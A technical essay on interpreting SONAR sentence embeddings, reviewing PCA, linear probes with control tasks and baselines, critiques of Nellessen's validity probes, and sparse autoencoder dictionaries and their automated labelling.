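For the code probe's 96% accuracy, the same formulas give a gap of 3.5σ and a variance of 4.1σ². That variance is only about a quarter larger than grammar's, so the difference in accuracy doesn't explain why PCA separated code and not grammar. The choice of examples may explain it, because Nellessen gave all the functions the same name, and many seem to have done similar things, such as printing a string. With so little other variation in the sample, validity could easily become one of the first components, even if SONAR encodes it no more strongly than grammaticality.

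Lampinen, Chan and Hermann produced this kind of mismatch on purpose in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). They trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs to report two facts about each list. The easy fact was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on held-out data, and each fact determined exactly one output. Yet the easy fact explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. In a plot of the first two principal components, the points formed two clusters according to the easy fact, and the hard fact had almost no visible effect.

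Training a network on the hard fact first narrowed the difference but didn't remove it. Lampinen and colleagues also found that the variance due to the easy fact kept growing long after the network had learned it. So the variance due to a property is a poor measure of how well the network has learned it or how much the output depends on it. SONAR may behave differently, since these were small networks trained with labels, but nothing in its training favors giving important properties a large variance.

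Training the probe on the scores for the first 2, 10, 50 and 200 principal components in turn can show which components encode a property. If accuracy on held-out sentences rises from near 50% with two components to 90% with 200, the information is in the directions that the plot left out.

### What a linear probe computes

Logistic regression converts an embedding z into a probability p that the text is correct:

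p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w · z + b

Training sets the 1,024 weights in w and the constant b. A score s of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. If yᵢ is 1 for a correct text and 0 for an incorrect one, training minimises

−(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²

The first part is the cross-entropy, and the last term penalises large weights, which is called L2 regularisation. Without it, if a boundary separates the training texts perfectly, lengthening w always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, used this formula on language models and chose α by testing a range of values on sentences outside the training set. The final accuracy must be measured on a third set, because the second was already used to choose α.

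The penalty depends on the scale of the embeddings, and the numbers in SONAR's embeddings have a standard deviation of only 0.0074. A probe on these embeddings needs weights about 135 times larger to get the same scores as a probe on coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the penalty about 18,000 times larger. A value of α that suits most models could therefore be much too strong for SONAR. Wang and colleagues avoid this by subtracting each coordinate's training-set mean and dividing by its training-set standard deviation. Standardising is more clearly useful here than in PCA, since the probe can still give a coordinate a small weight.

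Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, use a simpler probe with no α, where w is the difference between the two groups' mean embeddings. Logistic regression with a very strong penalty gives nearly the same direction. Both methods ignore how widely the embeddings vary along each direction, so a small accidental difference in topic between the groups can add a lot of noise. With a weaker penalty, logistic regression can give high-variance directions less weight.

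High training accuracy is weak evidence that SONAR embeddings encode a concept, because a linear probe on them can usually fit any labelling of up to 1,025 texts, and about half of all labellings of 2,050. Nellessen's grammar probe scored 94% in training and 93% on the test set, so it barely overfitted. The training score below 100% also suggests that he used more than 1,025 training sentences, a regularization penalty, or a limit on the number of training steps.

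### Random labels and simple baselines

Good accuracy on a test set shows that the probe learned a pattern that holds beyond the training sentences. It doesn't show that the pattern is grammaticality, or how much the probe computed itself rather than read from the embedding. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from an encoding that loses no information. This is a particular concern for text autoencoders because they learn to preserve as much of the sentence as possible. A large probe could in effect reconstruct the sentence from its embedding and then check the grammar.

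To measure how much a probe memorises, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict it. They call this a control task. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On the vectors of ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and predicted the random labels with 71.2% accuracy. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. The extra layer improved accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points but made the probe much better at memorising.

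The control score also depends on the vectors. The same linear probe was less selective on ELMo's first layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang think this may be because words are easier to identify in the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, even though other tests suggested that it did little learning of its own. The paper therefore questions whether accuracy on random labels is due to the probe alone.

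Random labels must be adapted for whole sentences. If every sentence has its own random label, there is no rule to learn, so held-out accuracy stays near 50% for any probe. Such a test can still reveal leaks between the training and test sets and show how much accuracy varies by chance. Li and Kim ran each probe 100 times with real labels and with shuffled ones, and counted it as successful only if its accuracy was significantly higher with the real labels, by at least 5 points.

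Shuffling labels within groups can rule out a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this method to language models, where a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning partly predicted its label. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position preserved the link between position and label but removed any other. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 cases. For SONAR, one could shuffle the labels among sentences of equal length. A probe trained on these shuffled labels can exploit length but not grammar, so its accuracy is the baseline for the real probe.

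Simple classifiers that don't use the embeddings provide another comparison. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, built ten probing tasks with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences each. In one task, which resembles Nellessen's grammar test, they swapped two neighbouring words in half of the sentences, as in "What you are doing out there?", and the probe had to detect the swap.

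| Input to the classifier | Accuracy on swapped words |
| --- | --- |
| Sentence length | 50.6% |
| Single words | 49.5% |
| Pairs of neighbouring words | 63.8% |
| Autoencoder, final state as embedding | 62.0% |
| Untrained encoder, maximum over words | 70.6% |
| Autoencoder, maximum over words | 71.9% |
| Encoder trained to produce parse trees, maximum over words | 82.1% |

One of the autoencoders did worse than the word-pair baseline. The other scored 71.9%, but the same network with random weights scored 70.6%, so training it to reconstruct sentences added only 1.3 percentage points.

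Nellessen's jumbled sentences have the same words as the originals, so a single-word baseline should score near 50%. But jumbling a whole sentence breaks far more word pairs than one swap does, so a word-pair baseline could score much higher than 63.8%. Comparing the 93% with that baseline and with a SONAR encoder with random weights would show how much of it depends on what SONAR learned.

### Grammaticality and improbable word order

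A jumbled sentence is extremely improbable as well as ungrammatical, so the grammar probe may have found a direction for unusual word sequences in general, not just ungrammatical ones. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference between ungrammatical and improbable sentences with "The key to the cabinets are on the table", which is ungrammatical but a common type of mistake. People are probably more likely to write it than many long, grammatical sentences with an odd meaning.

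Their experiments suggest that detecting jumbled sentences is an easy test. They took 50,000 sentences and randomly inserted words, deleted words or shuffled five neighbouring tokens, then trained probes on six language models to recognise the altered sentences. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen good sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. On BLiMP, a benchmark of pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself", these probes had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.79. Probes trained on BLiMP and tested on the altered sentences reached 0.97 or 0.98.

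If the probe's scores for the two classes are normally distributed with equal variance, Nellessen's 93% accuracy corresponds to an AUC of 0.98. That is about as good as the results on crude alterations, but a SONAR probe trained on jumbled text might do much worse on subtle errors such as wrong agreement. The same probe could be tested on BLiMP without retraining.

There is fairly good evidence that grammaticality and probability are different directions in ordinary language models. Li and Kim trained probes on sets in which the grammatical sentences were among the least probable and the ungrammatical ones among the most probable. If the probes had been detecting probability, they should have failed on new sentences, but across 25 models their average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points. Wang and colleagues found only moderate correlations between probe scores and the models' own probabilities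 (0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP). Their probes were also worse than those probabilities at spotting implausible sentences such as "The actor won the battle", as expected of probes that respond mainly to grammar.

Neither study used SONAR, whose encoder was trained on translation rather than next-word prediction. But Li and Kim's test requires only a list of sentences with known probabilities, so it would work on SONAR embeddings too.

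In the study by Wang and colleagues, probes trained on English also worked to some extent in six other languages. With the largest Gemma model, the AUC ranged from 0.65 for Russian to 0.83 for Swedish. This transfer shows that the probes aren't detecting particular English words, but it doesn't settle the question, because jumbled Spanish is as improbable as jumbled English.

The "grammaticality" direction could instead come from SONAR's denoising loss. The encoder could mark a corrupted sentence's embedding as damaged, much as it might mark the source language, so that the decoder can restore the sentence. The direction would then signal that the input needs repair. Refitting the probe on embeddings from a version of SONAR trained without the denoising loss would test this explanation. Duquenne and colleagues trained such versions to compare losses.

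### Cues in code, sums and chess games

The code probe may have learned to recognise particular tokens. Nellessen's valid functions performed tasks such as printing a string or adding an entry to a dictionary, and his invalid ones contained errors such as dividing by zero. If "/ 0" appeared only in the invalid functions, a classifier could detect it without knowing any Python. A stricter test would use pairs with the same tokens, such as "x = 0 / 1", which runs, and "x = 1 / 0", which doesn't. Swapping two lines can also create such a pair, since a program that prints a variable before defining it will fail. Testing on a kind of error absent from the training set, such as a missing bracket, would show whether the probe has learned anything about validity in general.

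The result for addition may have a similar explanation. Nellessen used sentences of the form "The result of X + Y is Z", where Z was either the true sum or a random number. If X, Y and the random answers all ranged from 0 to 99, about half of the true sums would have three digits, while none of the random answers would. A classifier that called only three-digit answers correct would then be right about 75% of the time without doing any addition, which is close to the probe's score of 76%.

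This shortcut would also explain why the correct sums formed two groups in Nellessen's plot of probe scores, one of which the probe misclassified as incorrect. However, if the ranges were the same for multiplication, the shortcut should have given about 97% accuracy there, because products are usually much larger. The actual accuracy was below chance. The write-up doesn't specify the ranges, so they may have differed between operations, or the probe may have used something else. A baseline that uses only the number of digits in Z would help determine whether the probe relied on this shortcut.

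A probe that finds nothing should score at chance, about 50%. A lower score on a small test set may be noise. With 50 test sentences, for example, 43% is only one standard error below chance. But a score far below chance on a large test set means that the probe learned a pattern that reverses between the training and test data.

A probe can misclassify test examples when correct and incorrect examples come in pairs that are split between the training and test sets. Suppose "The result of 9 − 4 is 5" is in the training set and "The result of 9 − 4 is 7" is in the test set. Their embeddings are probably close together, so a probe that has partly memorised the first will also classify the second as correct. Keeping both versions in the same set avoids this.

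In another task, Conneau and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in half of the sentences, and a classifier had to detect the replacement. The single-word baseline scored 38.0%, which is too far below 50% to be chance with 10,000 test sentences. The score was probably so low because they allowed no word to serve as a replacement in both the training and test sets. A word used as a replacement in training could therefore appear in the test set only in its normal place, where the baseline would wrongly count it as a sign of tampering.

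The chess embeddings may not have contained the full games. One move by each player takes about 12 characters in standard notation, so 20 pairs take about 240, which is near the length at which SONAR's reconstructions seem to deteriorate, according to Pochinkov's reading of the Large Concept Model experiments. Random strings of moves are also harder for the decoder to guess than English. If the decoder can't reconstruct a game from its embedding, failing to predict the board is weak evidence that SONAR doesn't represent chess positions. Starting with games of five or ten moves would avoid this problem.

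### The compression hypothesis

Nellessen suggests that SONAR learns correctness because valid text is easier to compress. Grammar and programming rules make text more predictable, so an encoder and decoder that use them can store more in the same space. He attributes the weaker results for arithmetic and chess to their rarity in the training data.

The available description of the training data doesn't support his claim that it contained a lot of code. Duquenne and colleagues trained SONAR on the sentence pairs used for Meta's NLLB translation model, which were human translations, machine translations and pairs mined from the web. They don't name a code corpus. Some code may have entered through the mined text, but it would have been rare, and high accuracy on rare material makes token cues a likelier explanation than learned knowledge of Python.

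Compression alone also doesn't train the encoder to record whether text is valid. If nearly all training text is valid, a marker for validity would take up space in the embedding while giving the decoder almost no information. The marker becomes useful only if the model must also reconstruct invalid text or receives damaged input, as in the denoising task. A probe could still succeed without a marker, because jumbled sentences are unlike anything the encoder learned to handle and their embeddings may lie in an unusual region.

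The hypothesis is also hard to distinguish from the view that the probe detects improbable text. The shortest code for a text of probability P takes about −log₂ P bits, so saying that valid text compresses better is nearly the same as saying it is more probable. The two explanations differ only if SONAR compresses valid text better than expected from its probability alone.

An experiment to separate them would need valid and invalid texts of equal probability and length, drawn from both common and rare material. A separate language model could estimate the probabilities. The experiment would record the probe's score for each text and how accurately SONAR reconstructs it.

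| Explanation | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| Compression through rules | At equal probability, valid texts get higher probe scores and better reconstructions |
| Detection of improbable text | Scores follow probability, and validity adds nothing once probability is equal |
| Token cues | Scores fall to chance when valid and invalid texts use the same tokens |

Round trips matter here because Nellessen's hypothesis is about reconstruction, which his experiments didn't measure. Even if probe scores matched reconstructions well, that correlation wouldn't show that the decoder uses the probe's direction.

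### When a linear probe finds nothing

A failed linear probe shows only that the probe didn't find a usable linear direction with the data it was given. Nellessen acknowledges that SONAR could represent the chessboard nonlinearly, which his probes would miss.

Addition shows how this can happen. In an embedding where three directions recorded X, Y and Z perfectly, correct sums would lie on the plane X + Y − Z = 0 and wrong answers would lie on both sides of it. If wrong answers were too high as often as they were too low, and by the same amount on average, the correct and incorrect groups would have the same mean, and logistic regression could do no better than chance. A probe that also received the square of X + Y − Z would be right every time. The hard fact in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues is similar, because the 32 raw inputs determine whether a sum of four of them is odd,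 but logistic regression on those inputs would perform at chance.

Conneau and colleagues found a failure of this kind in real autoencoders. They trained a probe to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. Its accuracy was 88.8% on embeddings from an untrained encoder, but only 17.5% after the same network was trained as an autoencoder. It seems unlikely that training a network to reproduce sentences would make it discard most of their words. The researchers suggest that the embedding stores the words in a complex way that the probe couldn't easily read, even with a hidden layer. The autoencoder may also have lost some words, since it learned from parliamentary debates and the test sentences came from books.

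A small training set can also hide a linear direction. For the difference-of-means probe, assume that the embeddings vary equally in all d dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1, and that N training texts are split evenly between the groups. The expected accuracy is then roughly

Φ( (Δ²/2) / √(Δ² + 4d/N) )

The term 4d/N comes from the random errors in the two group means. If Δ = 1.41, a probe with unlimited training data would score 76%. In 1,024 dimensions, a probe trained on 600 texts would score about 63%, and one trained on 10,000 would score about 74%. If a perfect linear probe could reach only 60%, a probe trained on 600 texts would score about 52%, which would look like failure.

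Comparing accuracy with the majority baseline can hide a direction too. Suppose White still has a queen in 90% of the games, and the games with and without the queen are one standard deviation apart along some direction. The best possible boundary gives an accuracy of 90.1%, against 90% for always answering yes. But the AUC is 0.76, so the embedding contains information about the queen. Reporting AUC, or testing on equal numbers of games with and without the queen, would reveal that information.

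If a probe fails to find the queen, a positive control makes the failure easier to interpret. One could probe the same embeddings for something the text states directly, such as White's first move. If that fails too, the problem probably lies in the embeddings of long games or in the probe's training. If the probe finds the first move easily, one could next probe for the queen using a network with one small hidden layer, with random labels as a control. Success would show that the information is available in the embedding, though the network might itself be computing the position from the list of moves.

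## Splitting embeddings into sparse features

A linear probe can find a property only if someone has thought of it and collected labelled examples. PCA needs no labels, but in SONAR it can return at most 1,024 directions, all perpendicular to one another. The space may represent many more concepts than that. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to list those concepts without choosing them in advance.

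### More directions than coordinates

A space with d coordinates has room for only d perpendicular directions. A network can represent more than d concepts by giving them directions that aren't quite perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. Suppose that an embedding has two numbers and the model gives three topics these directions:

sport = (1, 0), law = (−0.5, 0.87), cooking = (−0.5, −0.87)

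Three topics, one of them sport and another law, can be represented in a two-dimensional embedding space by unit vectors 120° apart, with sport at (1, 0). An embedding of (2, 0) has a dot product of 2 with sport and −1 with each of the others, so the only positive value identifies the topic. A text about sport and law lies at the sum of those two directions, (0.5, 0.87). Its dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both topics are recognisable, though at half strength. A text about all three topics lies at (0, 0), as does a text about none of them. Superposition, the representation of more concepts than there are dimensions, therefore works only if few concepts are active at once.

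PCA can't recover these three topics. Each topic has the same number of texts, so the variance is the same in every direction and PCA returns an arbitrary pair of perpendicular axes.

Directions have much more room in 1,024 dimensions, where two random ones typically have a cosine of about 0.03. Even among 131,072 random directions, which form 8.6 billion pairs, the largest cosine would be only about 0.2, so the closest two would be 78° apart. But small overlaps add up when many directions are active at once. If 64 are active with strength 1, their sum's dot product with an inactive direction is typically about √64/√1,024, or 0.25, instead of 0. With only four active, it is about 0.06.

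PCA also tends to miss rare concepts, because they add little variance. A mention of a cat in one sentence in 2,000 adds only about 1/500 as much variance as an equally large shift in half the sentences. According to a comment under the forum post *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, another method can't learn rare features because it can't learn more directions than there are coordinates.

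### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an embedding z and computes

f = σ(W(z − b) + c)

ẑ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Here m is the number of latents, and W has one row for each of them. The vector b is a learned centre for the data, and c holds one constant per latent. The function σ sets all negative values to zero, and usually most of the positive ones too. The vector f holds the activation of each latent, and the reconstruction ẑ adds up the directions d₁ to d_m, each weighted by its latent's activation. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise the reconstruction loss, the average of ‖z − ẑ‖².

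The reconstruction loss alone would not produce meaningful directions. With 2,048 latents, the network could reconstruct every embedding perfectly by using two for each of SONAR's coordinates, one for positive values and one for negative values, but these latents would be no easier to interpret than the coordinates. Limiting how many latents may be active forces the network to learn directions that each account for much of a few sentences' embeddings.

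Early sparse autoencoders imposed this limit with a penalty, λ times the sum of the activations. The penalty also makes the activations too small. If a direction should have strength a, minimising (a − f)² + λf gives f = a − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4, a true strength of 2 comes out as 1.8. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) deals with this shrinkage by separating the choice of active latents from the estimate of their strength. Another design, JumpReLU, gives each latent a threshold, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

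TopK drops the penalty and keeps the k largest activations for each input. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch instead. For a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest activations, wherever they occur. With three sentences and k = 2, it keeps six:

| Sentence | Positive activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
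| A | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.6 |
| C | 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 |

If the directions are perpendicular, have length 1, and would reconstruct each sentence exactly with all the activations kept, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped activations. It totals 0.56 for TopK and 0.35 for BatchTopK, because BatchTopK uses one fewer latent for the simple sentence A and one more for the more complicated sentence C. On activations from the language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK consistently reconstructed better than TopK and about as well as JumpReLU. BatchTopK also lets the user set the average number of active latents directly.

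After training, a sentence's latents shouldn't depend on the other sentences in its batch. *BatchTopK*, a forum post about the method, therefore replaces the batch rule with a fixed threshold. This threshold is the average, over many batches, of the smallest activation kept in each batch. In the example, that smallest activation is 0.5. The result works like JumpReLU with one threshold for all latents.

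### From language models to sentence embeddings

Researchers first used sparse autoencoders on the internal activations of language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Huben and colleagues found that the learned directions were more interpretable, by automated scoring, than those from other methods. They concluded that it is possible to resolve superposition. However, the designer of a sparse autoencoder chooses how many directions it learns, so that number is not evidence of how many concepts the model represents.

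In 2024 researchers began to apply the method to the dense embeddings used for search. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used abstracts of scientific papers. It checked a latent's label by giving a language model the label and one abstract, then asking whether the latent would be active and how confident the model was. A workshop paper, *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* (2024), reported higher interpretability scores for dictionaries trained on text embeddings than for those trained on language model activations. That may be partly because the embedding of a whole document reflects the document's topic, and topics are easy to name.

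Search engines can use latents that nobody has labelled. *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Formal et al., 2026) indexes documents by their active latents, much as an ordinary search engine indexes them by words. Its models consistently beat similar vocabulary-based ones when searching in several languages or in subject areas outside the training data. This result shows that latents can help match texts, but gives little evidence about whether each one corresponds to a human concept.

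### The SONAR dictionary

Pochinkov and Darmawan (2025, *SONAR SAEs*) released sparse autoencoders for SONAR on Hugging Face. The largest one they use in their paper has 131,072 latents, or 128 for each of SONAR's 1,024 coordinates. It uses BatchTopK with k = 64, so the average latent is active for one sentence in 2,048. The choice of which 64 latents are active could alone convey up to about 790 bits, which is within the range of the rough capacity estimates for a SONAR vector.

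The model card lists about 1.228 billion training "tokens" from the data for Meta's NLLB-200 translation model. These are probably sentence embeddings, since SONAR produces one vector per text. If they are tokens of text instead, there would be perhaps 20 or 30 times fewer sentences. Training took about 32 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

The accompanying paper is *Interpretability of Text Auto-Encoders using Sparse Auto-Encoders: A Sandbox for Interpreting Neuralese*. The model card lists it as submitted to EACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference held in Rabat in March 2026. The card's suggested citation places the paper in the conference proceedings, but the card contains no statement that EACL accepted it.

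Pochinkov and Darmawan also compared four designs on a smaller scale, perhaps before training the large dictionary: JumpReLU, Gated, a normalised version of Gated, and BatchTopK. They trained each with 16,384 latents on about 10 million SONAR embeddings. They tuned the designs to have a similar average number of active latents, which matters because a dictionary that uses more latents per sentence can usually reconstruct better. The normalised version is meant to correct the Gated design's tendency to shrink some values and amplify others. The model cards give no reconstruction scores for these four designs or for the large dictionary. Pochinkov and Darmawan used BatchTopK for the large dictionary, which suggests that it did well, but they may have chosen it because its sparsity is easy to set.

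A similar dictionary for another model gives some idea of what to expect. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used e5-large-v2, an encoder without a decoder whose embeddings also have 1,024 numbers, and about 3.8 million sentences. Its measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Σ ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ ‖z − m‖²,

where m is the mean embedding. With 12,288 latents, less than 8% of the variance remained unexplained. Tripling the dictionary from 4,096 latents had lowered the figure only from about 8.6% to 7.4%.

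The median latent in that dictionary was active in about one sentence in 100,000, or 38 of the 3.8 million. The paper takes this as a sign that the latents capture specific, rare contexts. But even if only one latent were active per sentence, the average rate would be 1 in 12,288, eight times the median. A minority of latents must therefore account for most activations, and the rare ones may include many that contribute almost nothing.

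An FVU of 8% corresponds to an error about 28% (√0.08) as long as the typical distance from the mean. SONAR's decoder tolerated larger random noise in Pochinkov's informal test, so random errors of this size might do little harm. But a sparse autoencoder's errors aren't random, because it is most likely to lose details too rare to have their own latent, such as a particular name or number. With a text autoencoder, we can check the effect directly by decoding both z and ẑ and comparing the two texts.

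### A sandbox for neuralese

"Neuralese" is an informal name for information that a model carries in vectors without writing it out in words. If an AI system did much of its reasoning in neuralese, reading its text output would reveal little of that reasoning. A sandbox here is a simpler setting where researchers can develop methods and check the answers. SONAR suits this purpose because the text behind each vector is known, and the decoder can turn altered vectors back into text.

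Some experiments already connect the two settings. The SONAR-LLM model of Dragunov and colleagues takes in and predicts sentence vectors, so a SONAR dictionary could analyse its intermediate outputs. *ParaScopes* tests whether ordinary language models plan ahead. It trains a map from a model's internal vector at the line break before a paragraph to a text autoencoder's embedding space. If the decoder can then produce something like the coming paragraph, the internal vector held information about it.

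Methods that work on SONAR may still fail on neuralese, the vectors a model uses for its own reasoning. SONAR is trained to produce vectors that a decoder can turn into text and that are similar for translations of the same sentence. A model that reasons in vectors may not be trained to organise them this way.

### Testing the labels

A latent is only a direction with a number attached until someone works out what activates it. With 131,072 latents, people can't do this by hand. Pochinkov and Darmawan automated the work with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B:

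1. For each latent, they collected the ten sentences with the highest activations.
2. They asked the model for a short description of what the latent detects.
3. They gave the same model the description and 12 sentences in random order, of which four strongly activated the latent and eight were random.
4. The model decided which sentences matched the description, and they scored its answers.

The example on their results page is latent 41816, described as "sentences that include a lexical item referring to a cat". The model classified all 12 sentences correctly.

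Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a grader that answers "no" every time is right for eight of the 12 sentences, or 67%. Pochinkov and Darmawan also report F1, which combines precision P (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall R (the share of activating sentences found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Always answering "no" gives an F1 of 0, and always answering "yes" gives 0.5. Scores from 12 sentences are also coarse, because missing one of the four activating sentences lowers recall from 100% to 75%.

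A label that is much too broad can get a perfect score. Suppose a latent detects cats but is labelled "animals", and 5% of random sentences mention some other animal. The chance that none of the eight random sentences mentions one is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the wrong label would usually pass. In a million ordinary sentences, a latent of average frequency would be active in about 490, while the label would fit about 50,000. Near misses, such as sentences about dogs, kittens or a catalogue, would be better test sentences.

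Pochinkov and Darmawan acknowledge that using the same model to write and grade the descriptions measures self-consistency and doesn't independently validate their meaning. A vague description will score high if the model always interprets it the same way, even though a person might read it differently. A different model or a person should therefore grade the descriptions. As a baseline, the grader could receive descriptions of other latents chosen at random.

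The test also covers only sentences with very high activations. In *Generating text using NL to simulate activations*, the research group EleutherAI tried to predict the activations of a language model's latents from their descriptions alone. The group identified fewer than half of the active latents in arbitrary contexts, though it found most of the highly active ones, and it couldn't predict how strong the activations were. A fairer test of the SONAR labels would sample sentences from the whole range of activations.

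*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points to the more basic problem that a low score may come from a fault in the description, the grader or the latent. It adapts existing tests so that they don't need a description. In one such test, the grader would see four activating sentences and one random sentence, and pick the one that doesn't belong. Success would show that the activating sentences share something recognisable, even if it is hard to put into words.

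### Tracing latents back to tokens

A sentence-level latent doesn't show which words activated it. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, start from individual tokens instead. They studied three encoders that average their token vectors, as SONAR does, but have no decoder. They write each token vector as a sum of dictionary directions. Because averaging is linear, the sentence embedding s is a sum of the same directions:

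s = f̄₁d₁ + f̄₂d₂ + … + f̄_m d_m, where f̄ₖ is the average activation of latent k over the tokens

A latent with an activation of 2 on one word in ten contributes as much to the average as a latent with an activation of 0.2 on all ten.

Tehenan and colleagues used about 20,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English with grammatical labels. They trained their dictionaries to predict those labels as well as reconstruct the vectors, so it isn't surprising that the latents reflect grammar. In the version they analysed most closely, one latent responded mainly to adjectives such as "technical" and "major", with 92% of its activations on words that modify nouns. Another responded to numbers such as 400 and 1500, though only 63% of its activations were on words labelled as numerical modifiers.

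To find out which latents matter after averaging, they multiplied each latent's average activation by the dot product of its direction with the sentence embedding:

aₖ = f̄ₖ (dₖ · s)

If the reconstruction is exact, these contributions add up to ‖s‖². Nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most, and punctuation contributed far less. Nouns may rank high partly because they are common, since the method adds up contributions over tokens, but punctuation is common too. The embeddings also weren't centred, so a latent can make a large contribution merely by helping to reproduce the part that all the sentences share.

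The two kinds of dictionary also have different aims. The dictionary Tehenan and colleagues analysed has 64 directions for embeddings with 384 numbers, so it can't list more concepts than there are coordinates, but it can show how some labelled grammatical properties survive averaging. The SONAR dictionary is large enough to look for concepts in superposition, but its published labels don't show where in a sentence the concepts come from.

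The same algebra would make it possible to trace SONAR's latents without training another dictionary. Before σ is applied, a latent's activation is a linear function of z, and z is the average of the token vectors h₁ to hₙ. If wₖ is the latent's row of W, then

wₖ · (z − b) + cₖ = (1/n) Σ [wₖ · (hᵢ − b) + cₖ]

Each term in the sum is one token's share. If the label for latent 41816 is right, "cat" should have the largest share. But by the last layer, each token's vector also contains information about the other tokens, so a large share for "sat" might mean that the encoder stored information about the cat in that token's vector.

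### Dictionaries for untrained networks

A well-labelled latent may reflect a pattern in the text that the network did not have to learn. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. In automatic labelling, the latents scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained transformers. The usual measures of dictionary quality were also broadly similar, and both results held across model sizes and layers.

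A random network still gives the word "cat" its own vector, and some trace of that vector remains after each layer. When the token vectors are averaged, each word contributes roughly its own direction. Any one sentence contains few of a language's words, and a sparse autoencoder can recover directions from data that is sparse in this way. Consistent with this, Conneau and colleagues identified words from an untrained encoder's embeddings.

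A random encoder could therefore plausibly have produced a latent like 41816. The latent may well detect cats, as labelled, but a high labelling score for such latents is not evidence that SONAR learned the concept of a cat rather than preserving a word in its input.

Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing dictionaries with ones from randomised models. For SONAR, this means resetting the encoder's weights to random values, embedding the same sentences, and training and labelling a second dictionary with the same settings. If the two sets of scores are close, the labelling test can't distinguish what SONAR learned from what was already in the text.

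They also call for measures of how abstract a latent is, and SONAR's translations make one easy to compute. For each latent, find the English sentences that activate it and count how many of their translations also do. If the sentences and translations were unrelated, the expected overlap for an average latent would be about one in 2,048. High overlap would be good evidence of learned meaning, since nothing in a random encoder links "cat", "gato" and "Katze" by meaning, as long as the sentences don't share names, numbers or similarly spelled words. Low overlap would suggest that a latent labeled "cat" should be labeled "the English word cat". Many latents will probably show high overlap because SONAR's embeddings of translations lie close together, but the model cards report no such test.

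### Curved structures spread over many latents

Each latent has one fixed direction, but some concepts may follow a curve, like the character counts that Gurnee and colleagues studied. Suppose a model places the time of day on a circle of radius 1. If only one latent can be active at a time, a point at an angle θ from its latent's direction has a reconstruction error of sin θ. Keeping the error below 0.1 everywhere takes 32 latents, each covering 45 minutes of the day. If two can be active at once, four latents pointing to midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. can reconstruct every point exactly. Both dictionaries reconstruct the circle well, but no single latent in either represents the time of day.

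In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a curved structure. In compact capture, a small group of latents spans the whole structure, like the four directions on the clock. In shattering, each latent covers one small part. In dilution, which lies between the two, many overlapping latents cover regions of different sizes.

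They tested this on artificial data made by adding together known shapes, including spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. A dictionary of 512 latents captured the shapes best with about four active latents per input. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with many more, they became diluted.

They observed dilution in activations from real networks. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plainer account of the same research, uses temperature as an example. One latent, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end of the temperature curve, and another, for extreme heat, is active at the other end. Both labels are accurate and would probably do well in the 12-sentence test, but neither shows that the model has a temperature scale.

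A PCA plot isn't enough evidence for the curves, because PCA makes almost any ordered set of points look curved. Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B between the average positions for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday. The model's output probabilities changed smoothly, which suggests that it uses the ordering.

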